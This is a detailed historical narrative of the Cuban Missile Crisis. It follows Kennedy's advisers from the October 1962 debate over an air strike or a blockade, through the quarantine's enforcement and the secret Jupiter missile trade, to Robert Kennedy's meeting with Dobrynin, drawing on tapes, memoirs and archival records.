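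Kennedy and LeMay both thought that doing nothing would bring trouble in Berlin. When Taylor argued that American promises there would lose credibility without a response in Cuba, Kennedy said, "That's right." But Kennedy and LeMay disagreed about what Khrushchev would do after an attack that killed a lot of Russians. LeMay pointed to Lebanon in 1958, where the Soviets had backed off after American marines landed. Kennedy pointed to a recent round of spy expulsions, in which Moscow had answered two expulsions with two of its own. Neither case was much of a guide, because no Russians had died in either. LeMay was also wrong about the woods. The editors note that the missiles were far too large to move into dense woods with their equipment, though American officials took a few more days to realise this.

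General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, raised a doubt that helped Kennedy's argument more than his colleagues'. He found the alarm over Cuba hard to understand, because the Soviet Union had been able to do far greater damage from its own territory for months and the United States had not attacked it. Kennedy repeatedly returned to this point, saying that the missiles added to the danger but did not create it, and that within a year the Soviets would have enough long-range missiles to destroy the United States anyway. But Shoup was not arguing for waiting. He thought the missiles in Cuba would tie down a larger American force every day they stayed, and that removing them would require a full invasion.

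The Chiefs never accepted that a blockade could solve the problem, and they did not persuade Kennedy that the Soviets would let an attack go unanswered. Taylor did acknowledge to Kennedy at the outset that a strike might miss some of the missiles and would badly damage the alliances. Near the end General Earle Wheeler, the head of the Army, asked whether Kennedy agreed with the Chiefs about what to do if he chose military action, and Kennedy said "Yeah." He cannot have meant much by it, since the next day he again told the planners to prepare a strike on the missiles alone.

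LeMay told the President that he was in "a pretty bad fix", and Kennedy replied that LeMay was in it with him. Robert Kennedy's memoir attributes the first remark to Shoup and describes everyone laughing, but on the tape the laughter is slight and a bit forced. The recorder was still running after Kennedy, McNamara and Taylor had left, when Shoup told LeMay that he had pulled the rug out from under the President. Shoup's great fear was that Kennedy would act piecemeal, hitting the missiles first and then the air defences. The generals recognised that they had not persuaded Kennedy, and Wheeler said it was obvious that he wanted the blockade.

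Kennedy was less settled than Wheeler thought. Before flying to Ohio to campaign, he asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open until he came back, according to a private note Bundy made after the crisis.

### Writing the plans down

The advisers met at the State Department at eleven, and Thursday night's agreement soon broke down. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, took the notes, which appear in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Bundy said he had slept badly and changed his mind again, because a blockade would not remove the missiles as an air strike would. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State whom Kennedy had called in, wanted a showdown as soon as possible. Dillon and McCone also favoured a strike. Taylor argued that choosing a blockade now meant giving up the strike, because the missiles would be operational within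 a few days.

Robert Kennedy then said, with a grin, that he too had talked to the President that morning. He repeated his Pearl Harbor objection and asked for an action that left the Soviets some room to pull back. Toward one o'clock Rusk said that the decision was the President's and that the group's job was to give him fully worked-out alternatives. He set up two working groups. Alexis Johnson led the blockade group, with Thompson, Gilpatric, Martin, Meeker and Paul Nitze, an Assistant Secretary of Defense. Bundy led the air strike group, with Dillon, Acheson and Taylor.

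Taylor told the Joint Chiefs that afternoon that Robert Kennedy was also on the air strike team, according to notes published by the Office of the Historian. Meeker did not list him in either group. Meeker is probably right, because he was in the room and the Chiefs' notes are second-hand.

Each group began by outlining the speech the President would have to give, then worked forward from it, trying to foresee what might go wrong. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, the groups exchanged papers in the early afternoon, criticized each other's work, and returned it for answers. Meeker described a joint session from four o'clock in which the whole group spent about two hours on the blockade, answering some criticisms and changing the plan to meet others. When they turned to the air strike at about six, Bundy joked that his side had enjoyed poking holes in the blockade and would now have to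 suffer in turn. They spent little more than half an hour on the air strike, so the blockade plan was criticized for roughly four times as long and ended up better prepared.

On Thursday Thompson had wanted a declaration of war to make the blockade legal, but the President had disliked the idea. Meeker and the Deputy Attorney General, Nicholas Katzenbach, had since advised that the President did not need one. Meeker thought the American republics could authorise the blockade under the Rio Treaty, their mutual defence pact, if two-thirds of them voted for it. Martin expected 14 votes at once and perhaps 17 to 19 within a day. Robert Kennedy pressed him hard on this, because a failed vote would leave the President in an impossible position, but Martin stood by his estimate.

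Writing a timetable also revealed small practical problems that nobody had raised in general discussion, including two that affected the final plan. Martin realised he could not reach all the Latin American heads of state on a Sunday. Thompson said Moscow would need 24 hours between the announcement and the first interception to get instructions to its captains.

*Standing Committee Paper, undated* (Office of the Historian), a draft of the blockade plan, shows how much work the plan had needed. It still relies on a declaration of war, so it probably dates from before Friday's discussion. On the first day, the United States would contact Khrushchev and Castro privately and inform its main allies in Europe and Latin America. The President would tell the public on the second day. The government would wait for replies on the third, ask the Organization of American States to authorise force on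 the fourth, and ask Congress for a declaration of war on the fifth. The Navy would start stopping ships only after that. The paper favours this gradual approach because it gave Khrushchev a way out at every step, but it also notes that the allies would have plenty of time to talk Washington out of the plan.

The blockade papers set the fall of Castro as their maximum objective and stated that a full blockade might bring economic chaos to Cuba in about three months. Their minimum objective was to keep further offensive weapons out. Neither objective included removing the missiles already there, which had been Kennedy's aim since Tuesday. An adviser could argue for a blockade in conversation without noticing this gap, but someone who had to write down an objective and a list of steps was more likely to see that the steps would not achieve the objective.

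The air strike plan also had problems, which its supporters acknowledged in the Office of the Historian's *Paper, October 20*. Bundy had argued on Tuesday for a "surgical" attack on the missiles alone. The paper dropped that version because the aircraft it left intact would be too dangerous, and even the people who first proposed it no longer recommended it. The paper also called for a blockade, including a ban on fuel, straight after the bombing, in case the Soviets brought in more missiles. Kennedy would therefore still face the confrontation with Soviet ships that the strike's supporters had raised as an objection to the blockade.

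The drafters had the most trouble with the warning to Khrushchev. On Thursday the advisers had debated in general terms whether to give him notice. When the drafters tried to write the message, they reported that they could not produce one that would "carry conviction either in the following days of crises or in history", and that Khrushchev could make a damaging reply to any version. They recommended telling him nothing until the bombing began, but recorded that some of them thought a surprise attack would mark the United States as a reckless aggressor. They left both versions in the paper for the President.

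On Friday afternoon the supporters of the blockade themselves disagreed about its purpose. McNamara saw it as the start of a negotiation in which the United States would have to give something up. Dillon saw it as a way of delivering an ultimatum, with force to follow. Then McNamara and others from the Pentagon said that an air strike could still take place after a blockade had begun. This contradicted what Taylor had said that morning, and he still had doubts. Robert Kennedy seized on the idea of a later strike. If the blockade did not rule one out, the group could begin with the blockade and postpone its quarrel over what came next. By the end of the day he thought it was "pretty clear what the decision should be".

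### The decision of 20 October

The President pretended to have a cold, left Chicago, and met the National Security Council, the government's senior committee on foreign and military policy, at 2:30 on Saturday afternoon. JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) are unusually full, and the State Department also printed them in volume XI of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its documentary history of American diplomacy. Naftali and Zelikow distinguish four positions in the room:

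| Opening move | What would follow | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike | A blockade, and possibly an invasion | Taylor, Bundy |
| Blockade as an ultimatum | A strike soon afterwards if the Soviets did not comply | Robert Kennedy, Dillon, Thompson, McCone |
| Blockade to freeze the Soviet build-up | A later decision, once the Soviet reaction was clear | Rusk |
| Blockade to open negotiations | A summit meeting and trades | McNamara, Stevenson, apparently Sorensen |

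McNamara presented the case for the blockade and its disadvantages. It would take a long time to remove the missiles, cause serious political trouble at home, and might make the country look weak. In its favour, it would upset the allies least and avoid a sudden attack that might lead to general war. Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become ready during the blockade, and that there would be about fifty by mid-December if nobody attacked the sites.

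Intelligence officers told the meeting that 16 medium-range missiles were already operational and could be fired about 18 hours after an order. The CIA's more cautious briefing script put the number that could probably be fired that day at eight. By either count, McNamara's deadline for a strike had passed. Rusk asked Taylor whether the United States dared attack operational missiles, and Taylor answered that leaving them in place was the greater risk.

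McNamara also argued that the air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. The version the Chiefs wanted involved 800 sorties and would kill several thousand Russians. He thought it would probably lead to an invasion and to a major Soviet response that the United States could not control. Taylor repeated that this was the last chance to hit the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them.

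Robert Kennedy at first supported Taylor on this, and spoke of a last chance to destroy both the missiles and Castro. Later in the meeting he proposed combining the two plans by starting with a blockade, waiting briefly, and bombing the sites if the Soviets kept building. This would avoid a surprise attack. He came to support the blockade less directly than he later claimed. According to American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007), he presented himself in *Thirteen Days* as the unwavering leader of the officials who wanted a blockade.

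McCone and Dillon suggested giving the Soviets 72 hours before the bombing. Gilpatric doubted that a blockade and a strike belonged together, because he thought the real choice was between limited and unlimited force. Stevenson proposed offering American bases in exchange for the missiles, which drew a sharp response. Kennedy eventually said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade and to prepare a strike on the missiles and their sites by Monday or Tuesday.

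The participants disagreed afterwards about who had won. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* records Taylor telling the Chiefs that the decisive votes had come from Rusk, McNamara and Stevenson. Naftali and Zelikow think the President chose the tougher version of the blockade, favoured by Thompson, Dillon and McCone, and Kennedy telephoned McCone that evening to tell him so. But Kennedy had set no 72-hour limit. He had the strike prepared without promising to carry it out, so advisers who disagreed about what should follow the blockade could still support it.

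That flexibility had been the main argument for the blockade since Thursday. *Memorandum from McCone to USIB members, October 19* described the blockade as an action the United States could intensify or relax as circumstances changed. An air strike could not be scaled back once it had been carried out. Kennedy also expected the delay to show whether the Soviets had stopped work on the sites. If the blockade began on Sunday, he said, he would know by Monday or Tuesday and could choose his next move accordingly.

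### What the Air Force could promise

On Sunday morning General Walter Sweeney, who led the Tactical Air Command and would have carried out the strike, explained its details to Kennedy. The record, also in volume XI, is online as Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Sweeney wanted about 100 sorties to suppress anti-aircraft missiles and cover three airfields. He wanted about 250 more against 32 to 36 launchers, with six aircraft for each. On Wednesday the staff had estimated 52 sorties for the missile sites and nuclear storage. Sweeney strongly recommended destroying the fighters and bombers on the ground as well, which would bring the total to 500 sorties.

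He was certain that the strike would be "successful", but thought it unlikely to destroy every known missile even in the best conditions. Taylor said, "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles." The known missiles were probably no more than 60 per cent of those on the island. Photo analysts had located about 30, while a count of voyages by a Soviet ship suggested that about 48 had arrived. On those figures, destroying 90 per cent of the known missiles would have eliminated about 27 and left about 21. Analysts had found a larger share of the launchers, with sites for 36 of an estimated 40, and a missile without a launcher was of little immediate use.

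McCone's account of the meeting gives the 90 per cent another meaning. In CIA's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President, Attorney General, Secretary McNamara, General Taylor*, McNamara and Taylor could not absolutely guarantee that all the missiles would be destroyed, and put the probability at 90 per cent. A one-in-ten chance that any missiles survived would have been much better than the near certainty that a few would. The near certainty is the more likely reading, because the fuller record quotes Taylor directly and LeMay gave the Chiefs the same 90 per cent that afternoon as the chance of getting the known targets.

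Even a few missiles left after the first wave of an air strike mattered, because a crew that had survived and already made its other preparations might have time to fire before the second wave arrived. The CIA estimated that crews could probably hold the ready missiles indefinitely at two and a half to four hours' notice, with a final countdown of 20 to 40 minutes. The first wave would give them ten minutes' warning, too little for the countdown, but the second would give them forty.

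Robert Kennedy wrote that this meeting ended whatever doubt his brother still had. The President had worried that a blockade would not remove the missiles, and now he knew that bombing was not certain to remove them either. But he kept the strike in reserve and told the Air Force to be ready from Monday morning. He also gave up the limited strike he had defended since Tuesday. On Saturday he had said that the country could live with Soviet bombers in Cuba and had ordered plans to hit only the missiles, but on Sunday he agreed that a strike should probably hit the fighters and bombers too. McNamara, Taylor and Sweeney all told him that further strikes and then an invasion would inevitably follow.

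### The aim Kennedy announced

The Council met again on Sunday afternoon to revise the speech and had to decide what to ask for. The day before, its members had agreed that Kennedy should define the objective as halting "offensive missile preparations in Cuba". Rusk wanted to keep to that. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council* records him arguing for a standstill that United Nations observers could inspect, with other matters left for negotiation. Stevenson also wanted to demand a standstill.

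Kennedy asked why they could not begin by demanding removal and settle for less later if they had to. He then said he would accept nothing short of an end to the missile capability already in Cuba. McNamara replied that this would take an invasion. Kennedy said he was talking about dismantling the missiles. They were discussing the same sentence of a speech, but McNamara was judging the aim it stated by whether a blockade could achieve it, while Kennedy treated it as an opening demand that he could lower.

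Kennedy said on television on Monday evening that the objective was to prevent the use of the missiles against any country, and "to secure their withdrawal or elimination from the Western Hemisphere" (text in JFK: The Last Speech, *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*). McNamara had proposed the first aim on Tuesday evening, when nobody took it up. The first three of the seven steps Kennedy announced also match Tuesday's "little package" from McNamara: a blockade, close surveillance, and a threat of full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any missile launched from Cuba. The second aim was the one the group had started with, and the blockade could do little to achieve it beyond putting pressure on Khrushchev.

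"Withdrawal or elimination" also left the method open. Khrushchev could ship the missiles home or dismantle them where they stood, or the Air Force could destroy them. Kennedy called his measures initial steps and gave no deadline. On Sunday Taylor had asked him whether he wanted to keep the phrase "whatever steps are necessary". Kennedy kept it so that nothing in the speech would prevent him from going further. Rusk liked the word "quarantine" because it avoided a comparison with the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Anderson told the other Chiefs that it left room to escalate to a blockade later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

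Kennedy did not demand Castro's removal, although the US government had wanted it long before the missiles arrived and the first blockade plan had made it the maximum objective. On Friday Meeker had asked who would govern Cuba after an air strike, and whether the strike would solve anything if Castro stayed in power. Rusk settled the matter on Saturday when he argued that stopping fuel shipments would blur the distinction between getting rid of the missiles and bringing down Castro's government. Kennedy did tell the Cuban people that he expected them to be free one day, but he did not make this a condition. Khrushchev could therefore remove the missiles without abandoning an ally, and later in the week Kennedy could offer a promise not to invade Cuba.

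He also said nothing about American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and cut an invitation to a summit meeting from the draft. He made the demand broader than he seems to have intended by speaking of "offensive" weapons and mentioning the Soviet bombers, which he had been willing to accept two days earlier. Chang and Kornbluh record that the argument over the bombers went on well into November.

An hour or two before the broadcast, leaders of Congress told Kennedy that a blockade was too weak. Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright wanted stronger action. The meeting upset Kennedy, but he later told his brother that the congressional leaders had reacted much as the brothers had on the first Tuesday.

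### Running the blockade

On Sunday Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, told Kennedy that he hoped to use a cruiser for the first interception and that the Navy would follow accepted international practice. Anderson had not wanted to lead the Pentagon's team on the blockade. When McNamara asked him to on Saturday, he protested that they would be locking the barn door after someone had stolen the horse. He also thought the blockade would bring on a confrontation with the Soviet Union instead of Cuba.

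On Tuesday evening, the night before the blockade took effect, the advisers discussed what to do if a ship refused to stop. The newspaper report *U.S. Begins Blockade of Cuba; Grim Warning Issued To Russia* says the Pentagon had told reporters it was ready to sink such ships. In private, the group agreed that the Navy should fire at the rudder and propellers to disable the ship without sinking it. Kennedy asked what they would do if there was a fierce fight on deck and the ship turned out to be carrying baby food. They decided to concentrate on ships that were clearly carrying military equipment, but did not settle how to recognise them.

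According to Robert Kennedy, the president ordered the Navy to move the blockade line closer to Cuba the same night. The Navy had placed it 800 miles out to keep its ships beyond the range of some of the Cuban fighters. David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador and an old friend of the president, pointed out that this would bring an interception within hours, and suggested giving the Soviets more time to think. The president telephoned McNamara and shortened the distance to 500 miles. Graham Allison later questioned in *Essence of Decision* whether the Navy had moved the line as ordered.

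On Wednesday morning McNamara reported that two Soviet ships were within a few miles of the barrier and that a submarine had moved between them. The Navy sent the aircraft carrier *Essex*, whose helicopters could drop small explosive charges to force the submarine up. Robert Kennedy remembered his brother asking whether they could avoid having their first exchange with a submarine, and McNamara saying that there was no alternative. The President had already tried to prevent this on Tuesday, when he called the Pentagon to forbid depth-charge attacks. After talking to McNamara he allowed only a "noise type" of charge, according to Defense Department journals that the National Security Archive describes. At 10:25 a note reached McCone that some of the Soviet ships had stopped. The President ordered the Navy to leave them alone and let them turn round.

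Orders like these changed the standard operation Anderson had planned, in which a captain stopped whatever crossed the line. Kennedy and McNamara wanted to choose each ship, because they thought of every interception as a message to Khrushchev. McNamara and Anderson quarrelled about it in the Pentagon that week. In the best-known version, published by the journalist Elie Abel in *The Missile Crisis* (1966), McNamara demanded to know exactly what the Navy would do if a Soviet ship refused to stop. Anderson waved a manual of naval regulations at him and told him to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. Anderson later remembered a much milder conversation. The story depends on what the people present recalled years afterwards, so the manual and the insult may well be exaggerated. The underlying disagreement is better documented, because the Chiefs' own notes show what Anderson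 thought of the blockade before it began.

Kennedy had to decide how strictly to enforce the blockade when the tanker *Bucharest* reached it on Wednesday. The ship identified itself to an American warship and sailed on. Fuel was not on the list of forbidden goods, and the ship was unlikely to be carrying missiles. Some advisers still wanted the Navy to board it, so that Khrushchev would not doubt their determination. Others thought Khrushchev needed more time. Kennedy had warships follow the tanker while the argument continued, and on Thursday evening he let it go through to Cuba, against the advice of many in the group. He said he did not want to corner Khrushchev or push him into acting hastily. He later let through an East German passenger ship too, because it had about 1,500 people on board and too much could go wrong.

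The Navy did not board a ship until Friday morning. Kennedy himself chose the *Marucla*, a freighter sailing to Cuba under a Soviet charter but owned by a Panamanian company. Stopping it would show that the blockade was real without directly insulting the Soviet Union. The boarding party found no weapons and let the ship continue.

Kennedy kept his terms but relaxed their enforcement. U Thant, the acting Secretary General of the United Nations, proposed that the United States suspend the blockade for several weeks if the Soviets stopped sending missiles. Khrushchev accepted. The proposal was close to the standstill Rusk had recommended on Sunday, but Kennedy replied that the missiles already in Cuba had to go. He also increased the pressure with low-level flights over the island every morning and afternoon, and with ships that followed Soviet submarines until they surfaced.

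Thursday's photographs showed crews working on the missile sites at extraordinary speed. A group under Dillon wrote a new scenario for the air strike, which Rusk had called "chapter two" on Saturday. In Office of the Historian's *Paper prepared by Dillon's group, October 25*, the Navy would also begin stopping fuel shipments and would keep up the blockade until there was clear evidence that the bases were gone. CIA's *Background Material for 25 October* (1962) included another possible next step, headed "Political Path", which set out several ways to negotiate.

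## The record of the Jupiter trade, from first mention to removal

The "Political Path" paper of 25 October said that a negotiated end would probably involve Berlin or, at the least, the American missile bases in Turkey. Kennedy had already talked about giving up the Jupiters in Turkey a week earlier. He had since refused to open with that offer, but he never ruled it out.

### What the Jupiters were worth

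*The Cuban Missile Crisis: Trading the Jupiters in Turkey?* (Bernstein, 1980) traces the missiles to an October 1959 agreement. Under it, Turkey would own fifteen Jupiters, the United States would own and guard the warheads, and both governments would have to approve a launch. The missiles used liquid fuel and took hours to fire, and their skin was so thin that a sniper could disable one with a single bullet. A Soviet attack would probably destroy them on the ground, so they were useful only to a side that meant to fire first.

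Bernstein shows that Kennedy's administration installed the Jupiters in late 1961. In February of that year, a congressional committee had advised against it and recommended a Polaris submarine instead, which carried sixteen missiles and could hide at sea. Kennedy asked for a review. In June 1961, George McGhee of the State Department reported that cancelling the missiles might look weak after Khrushchev's hard line at the Vienna summit, and that the Turks strongly opposed cancellation. Several memoirs say that Kennedy had ordered the Jupiters out before October 1962 and was dismayed to find them still there.

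In a directive of 23 August 1962, the White House asked what action could be taken to get the Jupiters out of Turkey. It did not order their removal, and Bundy later told Bernstein that Kennedy gave no such order until after the crisis. In the same directive, the White House asked for studies of how to attack any nuclear installations in Cuba, so it had connected Turkey and Cuba seven weeks before Heyser's flight.

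Kennedy therefore had little military reason to keep the Jupiters. He had gone ahead with the deployment because cancelling it might offend Turkey and look weak, and both objections would be stronger if he removed the missiles under Soviet pressure.

### First mentions and Stevenson's proposal

On the morning of 16 October, McNamara told Kennedy that there were about fifteen Jupiters in Turkey. That evening, while trying to understand why Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba, Kennedy said it was as if the United States suddenly began to put a large number of them in Turkey, which he thought would be "goddamn dangerous". Bundy replied that it had done so. Kennedy had probably forgotten for a moment. Khrushchev made the same comparison in public eleven days later.

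Two days later, as the advisers discussed what to tell Khrushchev, Kennedy said the only offer that made sense, to give Khrushchev a way out, was the missiles in Turkey. Bundy thought a message about dismantling the Turkish base would be just as useful if the United States attacked without warning.

Stevenson had raised the subject in a memorandum to Kennedy on 17 October. He wrote that the United States could not negotiate with a gun at its head, but that Kennedy should make clear that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. On 20 October he went further and proposed that Kennedy accompany the announcement of the blockade with an offer to withdraw the Jupiters and leave Guantánamo. Arthur Schlesinger, who later saw the minutes, wrote that everyone jumped on Stevenson.

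McNamara had told the same meeting that the United States would have to accept the withdrawal of its missiles from Turkey and Italy, and possibly a time limit on its use of Guantánamo. The JFK Library minutes record no outcry at this. Kennedy sharply rejected giving up Guantánamo, because it would suggest that the Americans had been frightened into it. But he agreed that if the Russians raised the issue of the missiles in Turkey and Italy, the United States would have to acknowledge at an appropriate time that it was willing to remove them. He asked Paul Nitze to study the problems that removing them would cause in NATO, the Western military alliance.

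Stevenson's mistake was partly his timing. Robert Kennedy said later that the timing and the offer of Guantánamo had caused the anger, and on Monday he told Schlesinger, "Concessions must come at the end of negotiation, not at the beginning." Who gave the advice also mattered. Bernstein points out that neither Kennedy brother respected Stevenson, and that tired men who thought of themselves as tough heard weakness in advice from him that they accepted from McNamara.

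On Wednesday 24 October Ball asked two ambassadors how allies would react to a trade. Raymond Hare, in Turkey, answered that the Turks would resent having their interests traded away to appease an enemy. They were proud of not being anyone's "stooge", as they thought the Cubans were. He reluctantly suggested that the United States could instead make a secret agreement with the Soviet Union, without telling Turkey, and dismantle the Jupiters promptly afterwards. Thomas Finletter, the ambassador to NATO, warned that after one "horse trade" the other allies would wonder which of them would have to give something up next.

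Other officials tried to disguise the trade. Averell Harriman, an Assistant Secretary of State, wanted a general rule that neither superpower would station nuclear missiles in a country without its own nuclear weapons. This would cover Cuba, Turkey and Italy without mentioning a bargain. Walt Rostow, who ran the State Department's planning staff, wanted NATO to replace the Jupiters with a nuclear force at sea. Both plans needed the allies' consent, which could take weeks, but Kennedy wanted work on the Cuban sites to stop within days. On Friday morning he told his advisers that they would get the missiles out of Cuba "only by invading or trading".

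### Khrushchev's two letters

In his private letter, which arrived that evening, Khrushchev suggested that Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade and restrained others from doing so. He did not ask for the removal of the Jupiters. His offer was vague, but Alexander Fomin, a Soviet embassy official, had put similar terms more plainly to the American television reporter John Scali at lunch that day. Fomin said the Soviet Union would withdraw the missiles and never replace them in exchange for a promise not to invade. Bernstein notes that many American officials had expected to concede more.

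On Saturday morning Moscow broadcast a second letter. Khrushchev now said he would remove the weapons the Americans called offensive if they removed similar weapons from Turkey. The Soviet Union would promise not to attack Turkey, the United States would make the same promise about Cuba, and United Nations (UN) inspectors could visit both countries if their governments agreed.

Khrushchev demanded more in his second letter, but he also made a clearer offer. McNamara reread the first letter on Saturday and said angrily, "There's not a damned thing in it that's an offer." He called it twelve pages of fluff, which was harsh but largely accurate, since Khrushchev had never written that he would remove the missiles from Cuba.

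Kennedy was most troubled that the second offer was public. He said that a private offer would have left a chance to negotiate with the Turks, but that now they were bound to refuse. The advisers could only guess why the terms had changed overnight. Bundy thought that Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him. Thompson wondered whether the Soviets had misread a speech by the Austrian foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, as an American hint. The columnist Walter Lippmann had also proposed the trade in the *Washington Post* on Thursday.

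### Saturday morning: how the offer would look

Kennedy learned of the second letter during a meeting, when he read a news report aloud and someone asked whether Khrushchev had really said that. The transcript in *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) shows that he made up his mind about the offer almost at once. He said the United States had tried to get the Jupiters out the year before because they had no military use, and that to anyone at the UN "it will look like a very fair trade."

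Kennedy was thinking ahead to an attack on Cuba. If the United States turned down an even exchange and then bombed the missile sites, he would find it very hard to explain why, and Khrushchev would have a good excuse to move on Berlin. When Bundy asked who would find the offer reasonable, Kennedy said most people would.

Nitze said that the Turks regarded a trade as "absolutely anathema", and that Khrushchev might next demand the removal of all nuclear weapons from NATO. Bundy wanted to reply that the United States preferred the interesting proposals of the night before. Kennedy, who had been talking about this for a week, asked repeatedly what the United States had said to the Turks. Rusk told him that nobody had spoken to them. When Ball explained that doing so would have been extremely unsettling, Kennedy replied, "Well this is unsettling now George."

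That afternoon Bundy told Kennedy that the trade had "two different audiences". World opinion might like it, but the allies would conclude that America sold its friends to protect itself. Bundy called the allies' view irrational and crazy but "a terribly powerful fact", and said that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliance agreed with his assessment.

Bundy probably overstated the danger. Bernstein reviewed the records of each ally's attitude and concluded that West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands would have disliked a trade, while Canada, Norway, Denmark, Belgium, Italy and Greece would probably have welcomed one. The Belgian ambassador to NATO had privately suggested this exchange on Thursday. Bernstein had to guess at some of these reactions, and a government that privately wanted a way out might still have trusted Washington less afterwards. But the advisers were relying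 mainly on reports from Hare and Finletter, and had asked few of the allies directly. Dillon also noticed that the allies, if consulted, would advise against both a trade and an attack on Cuba.

Kennedy wanted a demand he could defend to both audiences and settled on a standstill, in which the Soviets would have to stop work on the sites and make the missiles inoperable before he would discuss Turkey and anything else, which he would then be glad to do. He expected Khrushchev to refuse to halt construction, but thought that would be better than turning down the trade himself.

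### Saturday afternoon: answering the first letter

In the afternoon, Kennedy complained mainly that the allies were judging the trade without knowing the alternative. They thought the blockade would continue, and did not know that within days he might bomb Cuba and the Soviets might then take Berlin or strike Turkey. "We all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow," he said, predicting that the same governments would then wish he had accepted the trade.

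The President's advisers kept returning to Friday's letter. Edwin Martin suggested a reply that thanked Khrushchev for the offer in it and did not mention Turkey, and Robert Kennedy and Sorensen argued for the same approach. The President did not believe it would work. He thought Khrushchev could not retreat from a public demand, and he told Thompson, "We're going to have to take our weapons out of Turkey."

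Thompson disagreed. He thought Khrushchev cared most about being able to say that he had saved Cuba and stopped an invasion, and that the demand about Turkey might only be an attempt to get more. He also thought the trade was worse than it looked, because Khrushchev had written about "means", which could include aircraft and technicians as well as missiles. If the two sides matched each other item by item, the Soviets would keep in Cuba the equivalent of whatever the Americans kept in Turkey. Kennedy answered that American planes and technicians would remain in Turkey too.

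In the end Kennedy agreed to try, and his letter to Khrushchev offered to lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba once the Soviets had removed the weapons under UN supervision. According to Bernstein, Kennedy also had the draft changed to stress later talks on easing tension between NATO and the Soviet bloc, as an indirect way to keep the Jupiters open for discussion.

This reply became famous as the "Trollope ploy", after a plot device in Anthony Trollope's novels in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. In his commentary on the transcript, Blight treats Thompson's contradiction of the President as pivotal. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, the historian Sheldon Stern calls the whole story a myth. He argues from the tapes that Kennedy never had faith in the plan and accepted it largely to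 placate his advisers.

The tape supports Stern's account of what Kennedy believed. As he approved the letter, Kennedy said Khrushchev was certain to bring up the missiles in Turkey again. But Thompson had given him a reason to try the smaller offer first, and Kennedy took his advice. Stern is more convincing when he says the letter alone did not settle the crisis, because it was only half of what Kennedy sent to Moscow that evening.

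### The U-2

Bundy and Blight show that the advisers had already agreed on the reply when they learned that a U-2 was missing over Cuba. Robert Kennedy's memoir gives the impression that the news came first and that the pilot's death shocked the group into finding a peaceful answer.

Gunners on the ground, probably Cuban, had already fired on four of the eight low-level reconnaissance planes sent out that day. An anti-aircraft missile was more serious because the Americans believed Soviet crews ran the missile sites. Alexis Johnson said that Cuban gunners might be undisciplined, but a Russian crew did not fire by accident. Kennedy asked, "This is much of an escalation by them, isn't it?"

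McNamara wanted to destroy the site at dawn, as the group had earlier planned to do if a plane was shot down. At first Kennedy went along, and even wondered whether to carry out the reprisal without announcing it. But he kept noticing that it would achieve little, because the next pilot would still have to fly within range of all the other sites. By evening he had decided to "keep tomorrow clean". Planes would keep photographing the island on Sunday but would not shoot back. If the Cubans or Soviets fired again and Moscow had not replied, he would consider destroying every anti-aircraft missile site on Monday. He had gained a day by planning a much larger response, and the Joint Chiefs were already recommending that the full air strike begin by Monday, with an invasion to follow.

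While Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara explained to the others what an attack on Cuba would lead to. The United States could not keep losing planes, he said, so it would soon have to attack. The attack would have to be all-out and would almost certainly end in an invasion. The Soviets would then probably strike the Jupiters in Turkey, and NATO would have to respond, at least by attacking Soviet ships or bases on the Black Sea. McNamara called this "damned dangerous". To make a Soviet strike less likely, he proposed disarming the Jupiters before attacking Cuba and having Polaris submarines cover their targets.

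Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why, if they were willing to give up the Jupiters anyway, they didn't trade them and save the lives an invasion would cost. Ball, who that morning had thought that even speaking to the Turks would be too unsettling, now agreed. He recalled that the week before they had thought this would be an easy and very advantageous trade. When Bundy asked what would be left of NATO, Ball said that if the alliance could not survive this, "it isn't that good to us." McCone had been outraged on Friday when Stevenson linked the two sets of missiles, but now he wanted to send Khrushchev a message that both threatened him about the planes and accepted his offer. "I'd trade these Turkish things out right now," he said.

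Ball and McCone changed their minds because they had worked through the military option and found that it also led to the loss of the Jupiters. No new information about Turkey or NATO had come in since the morning. Since every option meant losing the missiles, keeping them was no longer a reason to prefer one option to another.

Thompson still thought that any hint of a trade would ruin the chance of getting Khrushchev back to Friday's terms. When Kennedy returned, he agreed to try those terms first but insisted on talking to NATO about the Jupiters as well. If they invaded Cuba when a trade could have removed the Soviet missiles, he said, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war."

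### Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin

After the meeting a smaller group went to the Oval Office to decide what Robert Kennedy should tell Dobrynin when he delivered a copy of the letter. Bundy's memoir, which the National Security Archive presents alongside other accounts of that evening, lists the group as the Kennedy brothers, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Ball, Gilpatric, Thompson and Sorensen. Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy tell Dobrynin orally that there could be no deal over the Jupiters, but that the President was determined to get them out and would do so once the crisis was over. The others quickly accepted this. They agreed that nobody outside the room would be told and that the assurance would be void if the Soviets ever mentioned it.

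Robert Kennedy saw Dobrynin alone at the Justice Department at 7:45. Dobrynin cabled his account to Moscow the same night.

| Subject | Robert Kennedy's memoir | Dobrynin's cable |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | He needed a commitment by the next day, and said this was a statement of fact and not an ultimatum. | The President would like an answer on Sunday if possible, as a request and not an ultimatum. |
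| Threat | If the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would. | The Americans were determined to get rid of the bases, in the extreme case by bombing them. |
| Consequences | There would be dead Americans and dead Russians. | The Soviets would surely respond in Europe, and millions would die. |
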